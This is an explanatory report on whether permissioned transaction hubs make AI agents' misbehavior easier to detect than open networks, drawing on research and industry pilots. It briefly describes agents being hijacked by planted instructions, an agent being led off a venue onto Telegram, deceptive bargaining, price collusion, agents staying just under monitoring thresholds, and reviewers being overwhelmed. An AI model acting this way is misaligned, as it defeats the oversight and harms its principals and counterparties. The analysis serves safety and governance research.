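# Does confining AI agents to permissioned transaction hubs make their misbehavior easier to catch?

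## What a transaction hub is and what catching misbehavior involves

An AI agent is a software system that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for a person or firm with little human input. Companies use agents to compare products, place orders, set prices and bargain. Most of these agents still deal with people or ordinary websites. For example, Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, whose negotiators are still human. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, prepared for the country's AI Safety Institute. They expect agents to deal with one another more and more across company boundaries, where no single company can see or correct everything that happens.

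Researchers, companies and legislators disagree about where AI agents should transact. One camp wants agents to deal only through transaction hubs, which are shared venues that identify and log every agent they admit. Another would leave agents on the open web and give them common standards for identity and records. A third favors hubs that must admit any registered agent. Much of the case for hubs rests on the claim that misbehavior is easier to catch when it passes through one controlled place. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a hub and what catching misbehavior involves.

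### Agents, hubs and the open web

The term "agent" has no settled definition. Participants at a June 2026 meeting on payments by agents could not point to one, according to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026). Reid and colleagues use a practical test, under which an agent is a system that repeatedly plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools and observes the result. A chatbot that answers one question and stops does not qualify. For a proposed US law, the office of Senator Mark Warner uses a broader definition that also includes systems acting on preestablished rules (*Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market*, 2026).

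The narrower definition suits the debate over hubs because language models pose a problem that rule-based programs do not. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, points out that the same prompt can produce different outputs on different occasions. Passing a single test before admission to a hub therefore does not guarantee that an agent will behave the same way afterward.

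A transaction hub is a shared venue that agents need permission to join and that carries their messages, orders or payments. The operator runs the hub, sees its traffic and can enforce its rules. The participants are the firms and people whose agents use the hub, and an agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes one detailed design, with a component that holds the rules in machine-readable form, a marketplace where agents negotiate over tasks, and a component that logs all their communications there. Commercial arrangements are simpler so far. The law firm Freshfields (2026) notes that some payment services admit only registered agents.

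On the open web, any agent can deal with any other, and no single operator admits or expels agents. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in January 2026, works this way. Reid and colleagues describe users having it check them in for flights and deal with customer-service systems, with no list of approved counterparties.

Hubs and the open web are the ends of a scale. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term permeability for how far events inside an agent marketplace can affect the outside economy, and the reverse. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, regard a completely sealed marketplace as useless for real commerce, since agents must eventually pay people and obtain things from ordinary businesses. In a completely permeable one, agents simply take part in the existing economy. The researchers think the world is drifting toward the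 permeable end, because no single actor controls permeability and reducing it would take coordination.

A hub with gated exits lies between the two ends. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a later paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), proposes a marketplace whose designers define, monitor and gate every channel to the outside. Agents would get outside data through vetted interfaces instead of browsing freely, and a human would check payments, code and outgoing messages before they took effect. The paper also describes a weakness of this arrangement, which it calls the leakage problem. The marketplace is useful only if it can affect the world, and every channel through which it does so can also let harm out. Human checkers may not help much if the agents produce more requests than people can read. To judge how well a hub confines its agents, one therefore needs to know how many exits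 it has and who guards them.

### Who governs the agents, and who may deal with whom

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers, according to the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

- Under singular governance, one organization controls every agent in the system. A company whose help-desk agents pass tickets to one another is an example. It can inspect, change or switch off all of them.
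- Under federated governance, several organizations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. The participants may write the rules together, or a mediating party such as a marketplace may set them. Each organization governs its own agents and loses direct reach over everyone else's.
- In open environments there is no common authority. An agent's safest assumption is that any counterparty may be hostile, and such order as exists comes from standards that participants adopt voluntarily.

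A hub that serves many firms belongs to the federated tier, and its operator does not have the kind of control that a company has over its own systems. The operator sees what crosses between agents, but does not automatically see how a participant built its agent, what instructions the agent has, or what the agent does elsewhere. According to Reid and colleagues, each organization's logs and monitoring stay within that organization unless someone builds a way to join them.

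A year earlier, economists and computer scientists at Microsoft Research drew a different contrast, between unscripted and unrestricted interaction (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025, *The Agentic Economy*). Interaction is unscripted when agents can talk in free-form language instead of filling in fixed forms, which depends on technology. It is unrestricted when an agent may deal with whomever it likes, which depends on markets and governance. Two agents may be able to talk but unable to do business because the company behind one of them forbids it.

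If a few large providers impose such limits, the result is what Rothschild and colleagues call "agentic walled gardens", comparable to today's app stores. Their early example is the customer-service agents that Meta launched for business pages in March 2025, which only users of Meta's platforms could reach. The alternative is a "web of agents" that any agent can join, where consumers' assistants act like browsers and businesses' agents act like websites. Rothschild and colleagues expect walled gardens to be better at filtering out fraudulent agents, and perhaps to offer insurance against an agent's mistakes, but also to concentrate market power. The web of agents would need many companies and governments to agree on standards, and it would need ways for agents to find and trust one another.

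The two schemes overlap, but Reid and colleagues ask whether common rules bind the agents, while Rothschild and colleagues ask who chooses the counterparties. A hub can have strict, enforceable rules without being a walled garden if its operator must accept every agent that meets published conditions. The third camp's proposal depends on that possibility. But participants in the Clifford Chance roundtable observed that closed, vertically integrated systems were winning commercially for the time being, and some expected merchants to decide which agents could transact with them.

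### The four steps of catching misbehavior

"Catching" covers four steps that can succeed or fail separately.

Catching misbehavior starts with noticing that something is wrong. The next step is attribution, which means tracing the act to the agent that took it and to that agent's principal. With one agent, this is a matter of record keeping. Reid and colleagues warn that with several agents, investigators may have to reconstruct a chain of actions from different firms' records. They also warn that some bad outcomes arise from the interaction between agents, with no single faulty agent.

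Detecting misbehavior is a separate job from stopping it. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes monitoring, which detects suspicious activity, from containment, which limits the damage, for example by pausing an agent's outside calls or reducing its authority. Reversing the effects is often the hardest step. Once an agent has committed its principal to a deal with another organization, the principal cannot undo it alone. Reid and colleagues note that the remedies are cooperation, contractual disputes and the courts, all of which work at human speed. A hub might therefore flag a fraudulent order within seconds and still be unable to recover the money.

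We can use four measures to compare claims about noticing misbehavior. As an invented example, suppose a hub handles a million agent purchases a day and 1,000 of them involve misbehavior.

- Detection rate is the share of actual misbehavior that a monitor flags. If it flags 900 of the 1,000 bad purchases, the rate is 90 percent.
- False alarm rate is the share of innocent activity that it flags. If it flags 9,990 of the 999,000 innocent purchases, the rate is 1 percent.
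- Time to detection is the delay between the act and the flag. An order placed at noon and flagged at 12:20 took twenty minutes to detect.
- Coverage is the share of all misbehavior that passes through the hub. If the same agents commit another 1,000 bad acts elsewhere, coverage is 50 percent.

Even at these rates, the hub's staff would face 10,890 alerts a day, of which only about one in twelve would be genuine. The hub would flag 900 of 2,000 bad acts, or 45 percent, which is its coverage multiplied by its detection rate. Even a perfect monitor could not catch more than 50 percent, because the other half happen outside the hub. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, makes a related point: how well a marketplace can insulate the wider economy depends partly on the fraction of all economic activity that goes through it.

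The detection rate and coverage are hard to know outside experiments because nobody knows how many cases went undetected. Researchers can count the missed cases when they plant the misbehavior themselves, but the conditions are then artificial.

### The kinds of misbehavior to catch

Misbehavior here means conduct that an agent's principal did not authorize, or that breaks the rules or laws the agent operates under. It can be unintentional, and it can suit the principal. Five kinds come up repeatedly, and they leave quite different evidence.

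An attacker can hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in the web pages, listings and messages it reads, a technique known as prompt injection. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that found 506 such attempts in 72 hours. Sixty of them were duplicate posts from a single actor. The figure doesn't show how many attempts succeeded, but a hijacked agent can pass the instructions on to the agents it deals with.

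An unauthorized purchase can happen without an attacker. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a company authorizes its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during negotiations. The agent checked its limit only once, at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. To the seller and the marketplace, this would look like a valid order. The evidence of the error is in the buyer's own systems. Participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable raised a smaller version, in which a shopper sets a maximum of £200 and the agent finds the product for £202.

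Deceptive bargaining is harder to define. An agent may falsely claim to have finished a job, or overstate how urgently it needs a shared resource. It may also honor a series of small deals and then default on a large one. The evidence that Reid and colleagues cite for such bad faith comes from simulations. Because people accept a certain amount of bluffing in ordinary negotiation, a monitor cannot tell deception from hard bargaining unless the venue's rules define which tactics count as deception.

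Price collusion occurs when sellers' agents settle on prices above the competitive level. They may do so through open messages or hidden signals. They may also watch one another's prices and learn that undercutting is unprofitable, which leaves no conversation to intercept. Reid and colleagues point to German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36 percent after the stations adopted pricing algorithms (older software, not language models). Colluding sellers have little reason to report the collusion because they profit from it.

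Finally, an agent can stray from its assigned task or leave the venue where it was supposed to work. Reid and colleagues call leaving the venue "substrate escape." A counterparty might persuade an agent to follow a link or continue a negotiation over another channel. The security company Zenity Labs demonstrated this kind of escape with an OpenClaw agent, using planted instructions to make it set up a new chat connection and accept messages from the attacker's bot over Telegram. Once an agent leaves a hub, the operator can't see what it does next.

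### Why SWIFT and open banking are the usual comparisons

Hubs for AI agents are too new to have much of a record, so people on all sides use examples from finance. For decades, payment systems have carried instructions between parties that have no particular reason to trust each other. Davidovic and Tourpe attribute the trust in these systems to predictable rules, legal certainty and clear accountability. They see the central difficulty as connecting unpredictable agents to such systems without letting the agents make irreversible payments unchecked.

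SWIFT is a cooperative, founded in 1973 and based in Belgium, that carries payment instructions between banks. It is not a bank and holds no money. When a customer pays a supplier abroad, the customer's bank sends a standardized message over the network, telling the receiving bank or an intermediary what to pay and to whom, and the banks then move the funds themselves. SWIFT's *Who we are* reports more than 11,500 connected institutions and an average of over 53 million messages a day on FIN, its main messaging service. SWIFT resembles a transaction hub in that members need admission, use common formats, and send their messages through one operator. But its members are established institutions with staff and legal addresses, whereas almost anyone can start an agent, or many copies of one. Payment messages also have set fields, while agents may negotiate in free text. Because SWIFT never holds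 the money, it cannot return the funds if it spots a bad instruction after delivery. It has little time to spot one, since 90 percent of cross-border payments on the network reach the receiving bank within an hour.

Open banking is a set of rules and technical standards with no central venue. It lets licensed third parties, such as a budgeting app, read a customer's account data or start a payment at the customer's request. Typically the customer approves the request with the bank, and the bank gives the app a digital token that permits only the approved access. *Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards* (2026), from the North American data-sharing standards body FDX, lists limited consent and traceability among the purposes of such connections. OECD's *Artificial intelligence and open finance* (2026) explains that open finance extends the idea beyond payment accounts to insurance,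 pensions and investments.

The comparison with open banking appeals to people who want shared standards without a central operator, and to those who want a duty to admit, since some versions of open banking oblige banks to deal with any licensed firm. Participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable said that open banking had stalled partly because standards fragmented and institutions were reluctant to share their systems. Freshfields notes that agents can already use open banking to start payments directly from a bank account. The comparison is weakest on consent. A budgeting app's customer approves a known kind of access or a particular payment, but a customer who tells an agent to find the best price approves a purchase before anyone knows what it will be. A valid token cannot show whether the agent then bought what the customer wanted.

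## The case for confining agents to hubs

The fullest argument for hubs, made by Tomašev and colleagues in *Distributional AGI Safety*, starts from a worry about groups of agents. Most safety research assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the tasks people routinely do, will arrive as one system that its developer can test before release. Tomašev and colleagues think it might instead emerge from many narrower agents that hire one another. For example, one agent finds a company's filings, another extracts the figures, and a third analyzes them, producing a financial report that none could have written alone. No developer would have tested the group as a whole.

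The researchers propose a marketplace designed for safety. Its rules form one layer of defense, alongside minimum standards for each agent, active monitoring, and outside law and insurance. They expect every layer to fail sometimes, so the design depends on the layers not all failing for the same reason. The case for such a marketplace does not depend on AGI. The same problem arises when a shopping agent is hijacked or a ring of sellers colludes, because no single party sees enough, or has enough authority, to step in.

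### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a dental clinic sends its agent to buy a $6,000 sterilizer from a supplier's selling agent. The steps below combine *Distributional AGI Safety* with the earlier *Virtual Agent Economies*. They are a proposal, and its authors acknowledge that many of the mechanisms still need developing.

The clinic must register the agent before it can trade. The agent gets a cryptographic identifier, which lets it sign messages in a way others cannot forge, and the hub's directory links the identifier to the clinic's verified legal identity. Any helper agents it creates are linked to the clinic too. This lets the supplier see which business stands behind each offer. On the open web, the supplier might see only an account name, and one person could run a thousand agents that look like a thousand customers. The signature does not prove that the agent is doing what the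 clinic wants, because a hijacked agent signs with the same key.

The clinic also registers the agent's role, and the hub grants only the permissions for that role. A purchasing agent might be allowed to search catalogs and make offers but not run code or query medical records. If someone plants instructions for it to copy medical records through the hub, the hub blocks the request and logs the attempt. Outside a hub, these limits exist only if the clinic has set them up, and only the clinic would have a log of the blocked attempt.

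The agent reads the supplier's catalog through an interface that the operator has vetted and that scans the text for planted instructions. On the open web, it would read the supplier's page directly. The scan will miss some attacks, but when it finds one, the operator can remove the listing for every agent at once.

The two agents then bargain. The hub logs their messages and the main factors behind each decision, and every entry contains a digital fingerprint of the entry before it. Anyone who later alters an entry leaves a detectable mismatch. If the clinic receives a cheaper model than it ordered, an investigator can read the whole exchange in one place instead of reconciling two companies' records. The fingerprints protect entries only after the hub has written them, and an agent can still misreport its reasons.

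Before committing, the clinic's agent checks the supplier's track record. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al.) proposes signed credentials for this. A marketplace gives the seller a signed certificate that it has completed earlier orders, and a buyer that trusts the marketplace checks the signature. For high-stakes tasks, the seller would also put down a deposit, which would go to the injured party or an insurance pool if an independent AI overseer found that the seller had acted maliciously or negligently. An anonymous seller on the open web may have no deposit to lose and can come back under a new name.

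The deposit has to be larger when the hub is worse at catching fraud. Suppose a seller could pocket $6,000 by shipping nothing, would keep the money even if caught, and expects to be caught half the time. Cheating would pay on average unless the deposit exceeded $12,000. At a detection rate of 90 percent, about $6,700 would be enough. Deposits therefore make detection more useful but cannot make up for a hub that rarely detects fraud.

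Payments can go through a smart contract, a program that releases money when its terms are met. Those terms might include the clinic's spending limit. The program cannot judge whether someone has done a complicated job well, so the researchers would have an AI judge give the result a pass or fail. They note that this judge would need protection from manipulation. A person would approve consequential payments before they left the hub.

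The operator can also look across thousands of purchases. It can map who trades with whom and search for money moving in circles, or for supposedly independent suppliers whose prices move together. The clinic sees only a few quotes, so it could not find such a pattern. A pattern is only a reason to investigate, since honest suppliers also raise prices together when steel becomes more expensive. Experiments are needed to measure how much this wider view adds in practice.

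If the supplier's agent suddenly starts sending offers at hundreds of times its normal rate, automatic circuit breakers respond in stages. The hub first raises that agent's fees or limits its requests. It can then slow a whole section of the market and, in an emergency, pause all nonessential trading until someone has worked out what happened. Nobody on the open web is in a position to slow every agent down. This approach is modeled on the stock market, and *Virtual Agent Economies* cites the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in prices before people could react. The paper proposes that AI monitors flag anomalies and a second automated system place temporary holds, while people review the hardest cases.

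Finally, the operator can revoke the supplier's credentials, freeze its deposit and mark its past transactions for review. Revoking the credentials cuts the agent off from every participant at once. Without a hub, each counterparty has to learn of the problem and block the agent separately. The link to a legal owner also makes it harder to register the agent again under another name.

Willing parties could arrange some of these steps among themselves, such as exchanging signed credentials or holding a deposit in escrow, but they could not pause a whole market or shut an agent out of it. Even expulsion from a hub has little effect if the agent can do the same business elsewhere, so *Virtual Agent Economies* raises the possibility of laws against transacting with unregistered agents. It also warns against "walled gardens" and calls for open technical standards, so it favors controlled admission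 without a closed market owned by one company.

### Whether visible transactions are easier to govern

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues argue that a system of many agents may prove "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI, because overseers would regulate visible interactions instead of trying to align a hidden thought process. Researchers cannot yet read a model's goals reliably from its internal workings, but an operator can record and restrict the parties, times and terms of a transaction.

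That comparison is between many agents and one powerful AI, so it does not by itself favor hubs over open networks. It supports confinement only if misbehavior leaves a trace in the transactions and the operator's response changes what agents do.

Some misbehavior leaves no useful trace, such as the server order that broke a revised spending limit, or sellers keeping prices high just by watching one another. Tomašev and colleagues call for safeguards against this kind of collusion but give no test for telling it apart from honest pricing.

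Privacy measures could make misbehavior harder to catch. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let the clinic's agent prove it can afford the sterilizer without revealing its budget. Some versions would also make it hard for observers to link an agent's deals over time. This would protect the clinic from suppliers that profile their customers, but the operator needs those links to spot circular trades and maintain reputations. The hub's rules would have to specify who can access the hidden information, and giving more people access would reduce privacy.

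There is better evidence that outside enforcement can change agents' conduct. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had two AI-run firms repeatedly choose how much of two products to make, with prices falling as output rose. Firms in this setting tend to collude by dividing the market, each specializing in one product. The researchers used six pairings of three language models and ran 90 trials under each of three regimes. The first had no rules against collusion, and the second included a written ban in the firms' instructions. In the third, a program compared the firms' public output with fixed thresholds and imposed warnings, fines of 35 to 100 percent of a round's profit, and temporary suspensions. Firms could earn their way back to good standing.

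Severe collusion occurred in half of the trials without rules and in 5.6 percent of those with enforcement. The written ban did not reliably reduce it. The enforcement program never examined the models' reasoning, so the result supports the idea that an operator can influence agents from outside. A companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI* (2026), develops that idea into a general framework that keeps the rules and penalties in a public data structure outside the agents.

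However, the conditions were unusually favorable because the program had data on every quantity the firms produced, and the firms had nowhere else to trade. The researchers also measured collusion by market concentration and specialization, two of the signals that triggered penalties. A firm that learned to keep those two numbers low would have counted as less collusive even if it had found another way to keep profits high.

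A simulation of marketplaces is less encouraging. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) tested mostly scripted agents under varying controls, such as transaction taxes, random audits and freezes for agents with bad records. It reports that a strictly governed market was no safer than an ungoverned one and produced 40 percent less economic value. That comparison is weak because the strict market also had more bad actors and different payoffs.

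The tests that changed one control at a time give clearer evidence. Raising the share of audited transactions from zero to half left the average estimated chance that an accepted deal was harmful at about 30 percent. Freezing agents worked best at a moderate threshold. A stricter threshold cut economic value by almost two-thirds and raised the estimated chance of harm to 33 percent.

The audits were unlikely to deter the scripted agents, though, because those agents treated penalties as a cost and didn't change their behavior, whereas the language models in the collusion experiment could read the notices and adjust. Together, the studies suggest that a hub's sanctions work when agents can understand and react to them, and otherwise mostly add expense.

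Agents that react can also learn what triggers a freeze. When Aiersilan and Savitt scripted some agents to stay just below the hub's threshold for freezing them, the estimated chance of harm was 35 percent, compared with 30 percent in the ungoverned market. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to do this and would keep the triggers secret and changeable. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues instead told the firms every round what the program monitored and how to recover. Secret triggers are harder to game, but a firm has little basis for an appeal if its agent is frozen under a rule the firm has never seen.

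Tomašev and colleagues would still require each agent to meet standards for alignment, resistance to attack and safe shutdown before it entered the market, and they say the market's effectiveness depends on those standards. On this reading, a hub offers another chance to catch problems that training and testing missed. The evidence supports this claim better than the stronger one that transactions are easier to govern than minds.

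### Leaks, overloaded reviewers and cheaper rivals

Tomašev and colleagues concede several difficulties with their proposal. Better engineering does not eliminate the leakage problem. The clinic needs a real sterilizer, so the hub has to let out an order, a delivery address and a payment, and an agent could misuse any of them. They suggest testing different designs on narrow, well-defined tasks to learn which outputs are worth the risk.

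Human review does not scale well. If a hub handled a million purchases a day and a person spent two minutes on each, the hub would need more than 4,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Tomašev and colleagues add that a highly capable system might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers. If AI monitors referred only the difficult cases to people, the load would be smaller, but people would never see the cases the monitors wrongly judged routine.

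Safer agents may also lose business. Thorough checks take time and computing power, so a careful agent may be slower and more expensive than a careless one. If buyers cannot tell the two apart, they will tend to choose the cheaper one, which gives careful developers a reason to skip checks. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates will command a higher price, but they admit this is hard to arrange because it is not always possible to estimate the costs and risks of a complex task in advance.

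*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, by Anbang Ruan of the NetX Foundation, addresses the same problem by building the safety checks into the hub, so that no participant can save money by skipping them. Ruan illustrates the design with a detailed hypothetical case of cross-border settlement but has not tested it on real trade. Even if it worked, it would remove the advantage of careless agents only inside the hub, and an agent on the open web could still undercut everyone in it. This is the strongest economic reason for making a hub compulsory, since an optional one could lose the agents that most need watching.

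Requiring agents to use hubs in turn gives the operator more power. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might take control of the central infrastructure and disable its safeguards or use them against others.

### The hubs under construction in 2026

Payment companies are building parts of this design under the name "know your agent," after the "know your customer" rules that make banks check who their clients are. In August, Hong Kong began testing ways to identify agents in payment workflows (PYMNTS, *Hong Kong Tests ‘Know Your Agent’ Controls in Payment Workflows*, 2026). In September, Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, called "know your agent" the next compliance challenge for financial firms (Gordon, *‘Know your agent’*, 2026).

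Banks are also closing some of the uncontrolled routes. Four of the largest US banks turn away agents that use a customer's login, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Outside agents can view accounts but cannot move money on their own. JPMorgan Chase blocks agents from shopping with credit card details that customers have given them (PYMNTS, *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards*, 2026). Refusals like these could confine agents as much as any admission scheme, because they push payments toward channels where someone checks the agent.

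The card networks are working on those channels. Visa and Mastercard have released products for managing the risks of agents, as Adams (2026) reports in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*. On September 10 they and Ant International said they had begun work on a shared framework, built on a separate protocol from each company, for recognizing trusted agents across card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* that each network will keep its own approval and risk checks, so one network could still refuse a payment from an agent that another recognizes. The arrangement is closer to a set of hubs that accept one another's identification of agents than to a single hub where all the traffic is visible. The companies predicted that it could cut integration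 costs and make risks more visible.

*Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes the checks in two pilots that have gone further. In the first, Visa works with BILL and Billtrust, whose software handles business payments. When an agent starts to pay an approved invoice, Billtrust uses Visa's protocol to authenticate the agent, and BILL then completes the payment. This could stop an impostor but could not reveal deceptive bargaining, because buyer and seller normally settle the price before an invoice arrives.

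The other pilot is closer to the hub that Tomašev and colleagues describe. Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain payments unit, let an agent from the South Korean company Hyundai Card manage a euro account and request currency trades. Kinexys verified the agent's identity and authority, then compared each request with a digitally signed mandate that Hyundai Card had written and could manage. Kinexys's own agent could then carry out the trade, refer it to a person or refuse it.

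Checking every request in this way can catch problems that identity checks miss. If a company lowers its agent's spending limit and updates the mandate, the operator can reject an order that exceeds the new limit, even if the agent is still using the old one. But this first phase involved only one agent dealing with one other, so it could not show whether an operator can find suspicious patterns among many participants. Kinexys plans to involve many participants in later phases.

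Better identification might also reduce false alarms. Lev Brodsky, chief technology officer of the payments company FinteqHub, told Daly that fraud systems may flag a purchase made at 3 a.m. from a cloud server, although that is normal for an agent. Brodsky expects that building know-your-agent checks into these systems would reduce wrongly declined payments without weakening security, but Daly gives no data to test this prediction.

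Hyundai Card says its work with Kinexys has been a success, according to PYMNTS's *Hyundai Card and JPMorgan Test AI Agents’ Payments Abilities* (2026). But Daly reports no figures from either pilot on how many improper requests the checks stopped, how many legitimate ones they refused or how much fraud they prevented. To measure a detection rate, the companies would need to submit requests that use forged identities or exceed the mandate, and count how many get through.

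## The case for open networks with shared identity and records

Kinexys checked each request from Hyundai Card's agent against a signed mandate. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, so a supplier on the open web could do the same without joining a hub. Supporters of open networks think misbehavior becomes visible when agents carry proof of identity and leave records that others can verify, which they can do wherever they trade.

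In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) give the fullest catalog of the tools this would require. They compare the tools to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer in ways that training each driver cannot. They don't argue for or against hubs. A single company could use the tools internally, but Chan and colleagues also consider how each one might spread across the internet.

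### Six tools that need no central operator

Suppose the dental clinic's agent now looks for its $6,000 sterilizer on the open web.

The clinic can start with identity binding, which links an agent to a verified legal identity, as a hub's directory would. Chan and colleagues compare this to a license plate. Other drivers can write down the plate number, but they need the registry to find the owner. Similarly, a trusted intermediary could hold the clinic's name and release it only for a good reason, such as a lawsuit. Identity binding mainly helps trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible, though it may also deter fraud.

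Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a version designed at an August workshop by people from universities, AI companies and standards bodies. The clinic would register its agent with a third-party registry and receive a pseudonymous identifier. For a cheap order, the supplier might ignore the identifier or just confirm that it exists. For an expensive one, it could ask the registry what the agent is authorized to buy. Hadfield and colleagues say the scheme needs no new law or government body. Their proposal is partly a response to a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators eventually traced those agents to OpenAI, but an attacker who tried to hide might leave no such trail.

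An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent, which Chan and colleagues call an instance. Two copies of the same software can have different users and behave differently, so a supplier may want to block one and keep serving the other. Suppliers that the same agent has cheated could also use its ID to match their records. Ordinary login tokens don't allow this because each token works with only one service.

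Certification adds claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or whether a person approves its payments. A supplier could refuse agents that lack a certificate, and the issuer could revoke one after an incident. But a certificate's value depends on its issuer. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. A 2009 study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

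The supplier can also open an agent channel, a separate entrance for agents to its website or service. This makes unusual agent traffic easier to spot. If a malicious prompt starts spreading from agent to agent, the supplier can close its channel while human customers keep shopping, but it cannot close other suppliers' channels. Faster service could attract agents to the channel, but its rules don't apply to agents that keep using the human entrance.

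Incident reporting helps detect misbehavior because a company often cannot see what its agent does to others. If the supplier's agent passes malicious instructions to the clinic's agent, the supplier's software provider may never learn of it. People and agents who witness harm could report it, and these reports may be the only outside source of information about agents that run on private computers. But attackers could flood the system with false reports, and a victim of an anonymous agent may have little to report.

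Rollbacks help contain misbehavior by voiding or undoing an agent's actions. The clinic and supplier might agree in advance that their deal is void if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. Someone must still have the power to send the money back, as banks do when a cardholder disputes a fraudulent charge, and a rollback cannot make leaked medical records private again. Chan and colleagues also warn that easy reversals could make users careless, and suggest countering this with insurance that carries a deductible.

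None of these tools requires one body to see all the traffic. Several do require trusted institutions, such as registries, certifiers and banks. The tools also differ in how much they depend on wide adoption. An ID is useless if nobody else recognizes it, whereas a rollback can help the clinic even if few other buyers have one.

### Finding and checking a stranger

The clinic's agent still has to find a supplier and decide whether to believe its claims. Reid and colleagues call the open approach polycentric governance, meaning that several independent authorities operate in the same domain. An agent that takes part must be able to connect to infrastructure it trusts, find other agents that follow the same voluntary standards, and verify that they do. Agents that ignore the standards stay on the network, but participants can decline to deal with them.

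Project NANDA, short for Networked Agents and Decentralized AI, is an attempt to build such infrastructure. Ramesh Raskar of the MIT Media Lab leads it. The project's own paper, *Beyond DNS* (2025), proposes an index that does for agents roughly what the domain name system does for websites. (That system turns a name into the address of a server.)

The clinic's agent would first look up the supplier's agent in the index, which returns a record of no more than 120 bytes, according to *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025). The record points to a longer document, AgentFacts, which contains the supplier's cryptographic keys and a description of what its agent can do. The document carries signatures in a standard web format, so the clinic's agent can check who vouched for the contents and whether anyone has altered them. The supplier can update its AgentFacts without changing the index.

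The project calls its index a "quilt" because it joins many registries. A company or government can list its agents directly in the index, or keep its own registry and have the index point to it. The clinic could therefore find a supplier registered elsewhere without any single registry having to approve both agents.

NANDA's index is more useful for identifying an agent than for tracking what it does afterward. *TessIndex* (2026), which proposes a broader identity system, lists several things that NANDA does not fully define, including links between agents and their owners, a way to combine reputation reports, and a history of verified tasks. The clinic would want all of these after a bad purchase. However, Reid and colleagues describe NANDA as building a registry with scores for accuracy, timeliness and past incidents.

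*Beyond DNS* proposes a way to revoke an agent's credentials in less than a second. That would be close to what a hub offers, but only for counterparties that check the current record before each deal, because a saved copy would not show the change. Reid and colleagues are more pessimistic about decentralized credentials in general, because nobody is in contact with everyone who might check them. The usual solution is to make credentials expire quickly, which works badly for long-running agents.

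Revocation also comes too late if nobody notices the misbehavior. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), Jennifer Tang of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, points out that an organization needs to know how an agent normally behaves before it can recognize unusual behavior. Large firms probably have the necessary monitoring, but small ones often do not. The clinic is small, and on an open network it has no operator to monitor agents for it.

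### Whether openness exposes more

Supporters of open networks have three main arguments for why misbehavior might be more visible there.

One argument for open networks is that outsiders can inspect public activity without asking permission. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), Chen, Chen and Karray requested the same web pages as an ordinary browser and as various AI agents in October 2026, then compared the results. They found that a major news publisher was sending AI agents a page with a bank's sponsored text, which neither human readers nor Google's search crawler received. A person who asked an AI assistant about the news could have unknowingly received an answer shaped by an advertisement. The operator of a private marketplace could have prohibited such a test.

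However, activity on an open network can still be private. Anyone can compare web pages or read a directory, but outsiders can't read an encrypted negotiation between the clinic and its supplier, so the argument is much stronger for misleading listings than for fraud or collusion in private deals.

A second argument for open networks is that no operator can hide the record of what happened. Chan and colleagues note that companies may be reluctant to report incidents that would make their agents look unsafe. A hub operator has a similar motive, and it may hold the only complete record. With signed messages on an open network, the clinic and the supplier each keep evidence of what the other agreed to, and either can take it to a court or regulator without a third party's consent. This works when one side is a victim, but not when two sellers collude, because neither wants to show the evidence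 they both hold.

The third argument concerns who writes the rules. Chan and colleagues warn that a dominant company could shut out competitors by making its IDs or reputation scores incompatible with theirs, much as a restaurant cannot move its Yelp profile to Google. Companies that depend on advertising might prefer protocols that make it hard for agents to block ads. Raskar hopes to avoid this by settling on common protocols early, as the web did, but Walsh reports in *Who will own the AI agent economy?* that he thinks nine out of ten possible paths lead to corporate control.

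Shared rules can be hard to fix, though, because nobody is in charge. The internet's routing system lets any network announce, without proof, that it has a path to another. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally sent out false routes and took the site down worldwide. A hub operator could have required a verifiable version of the system, which already exists, but Chan and colleagues report that adoption has been slow.

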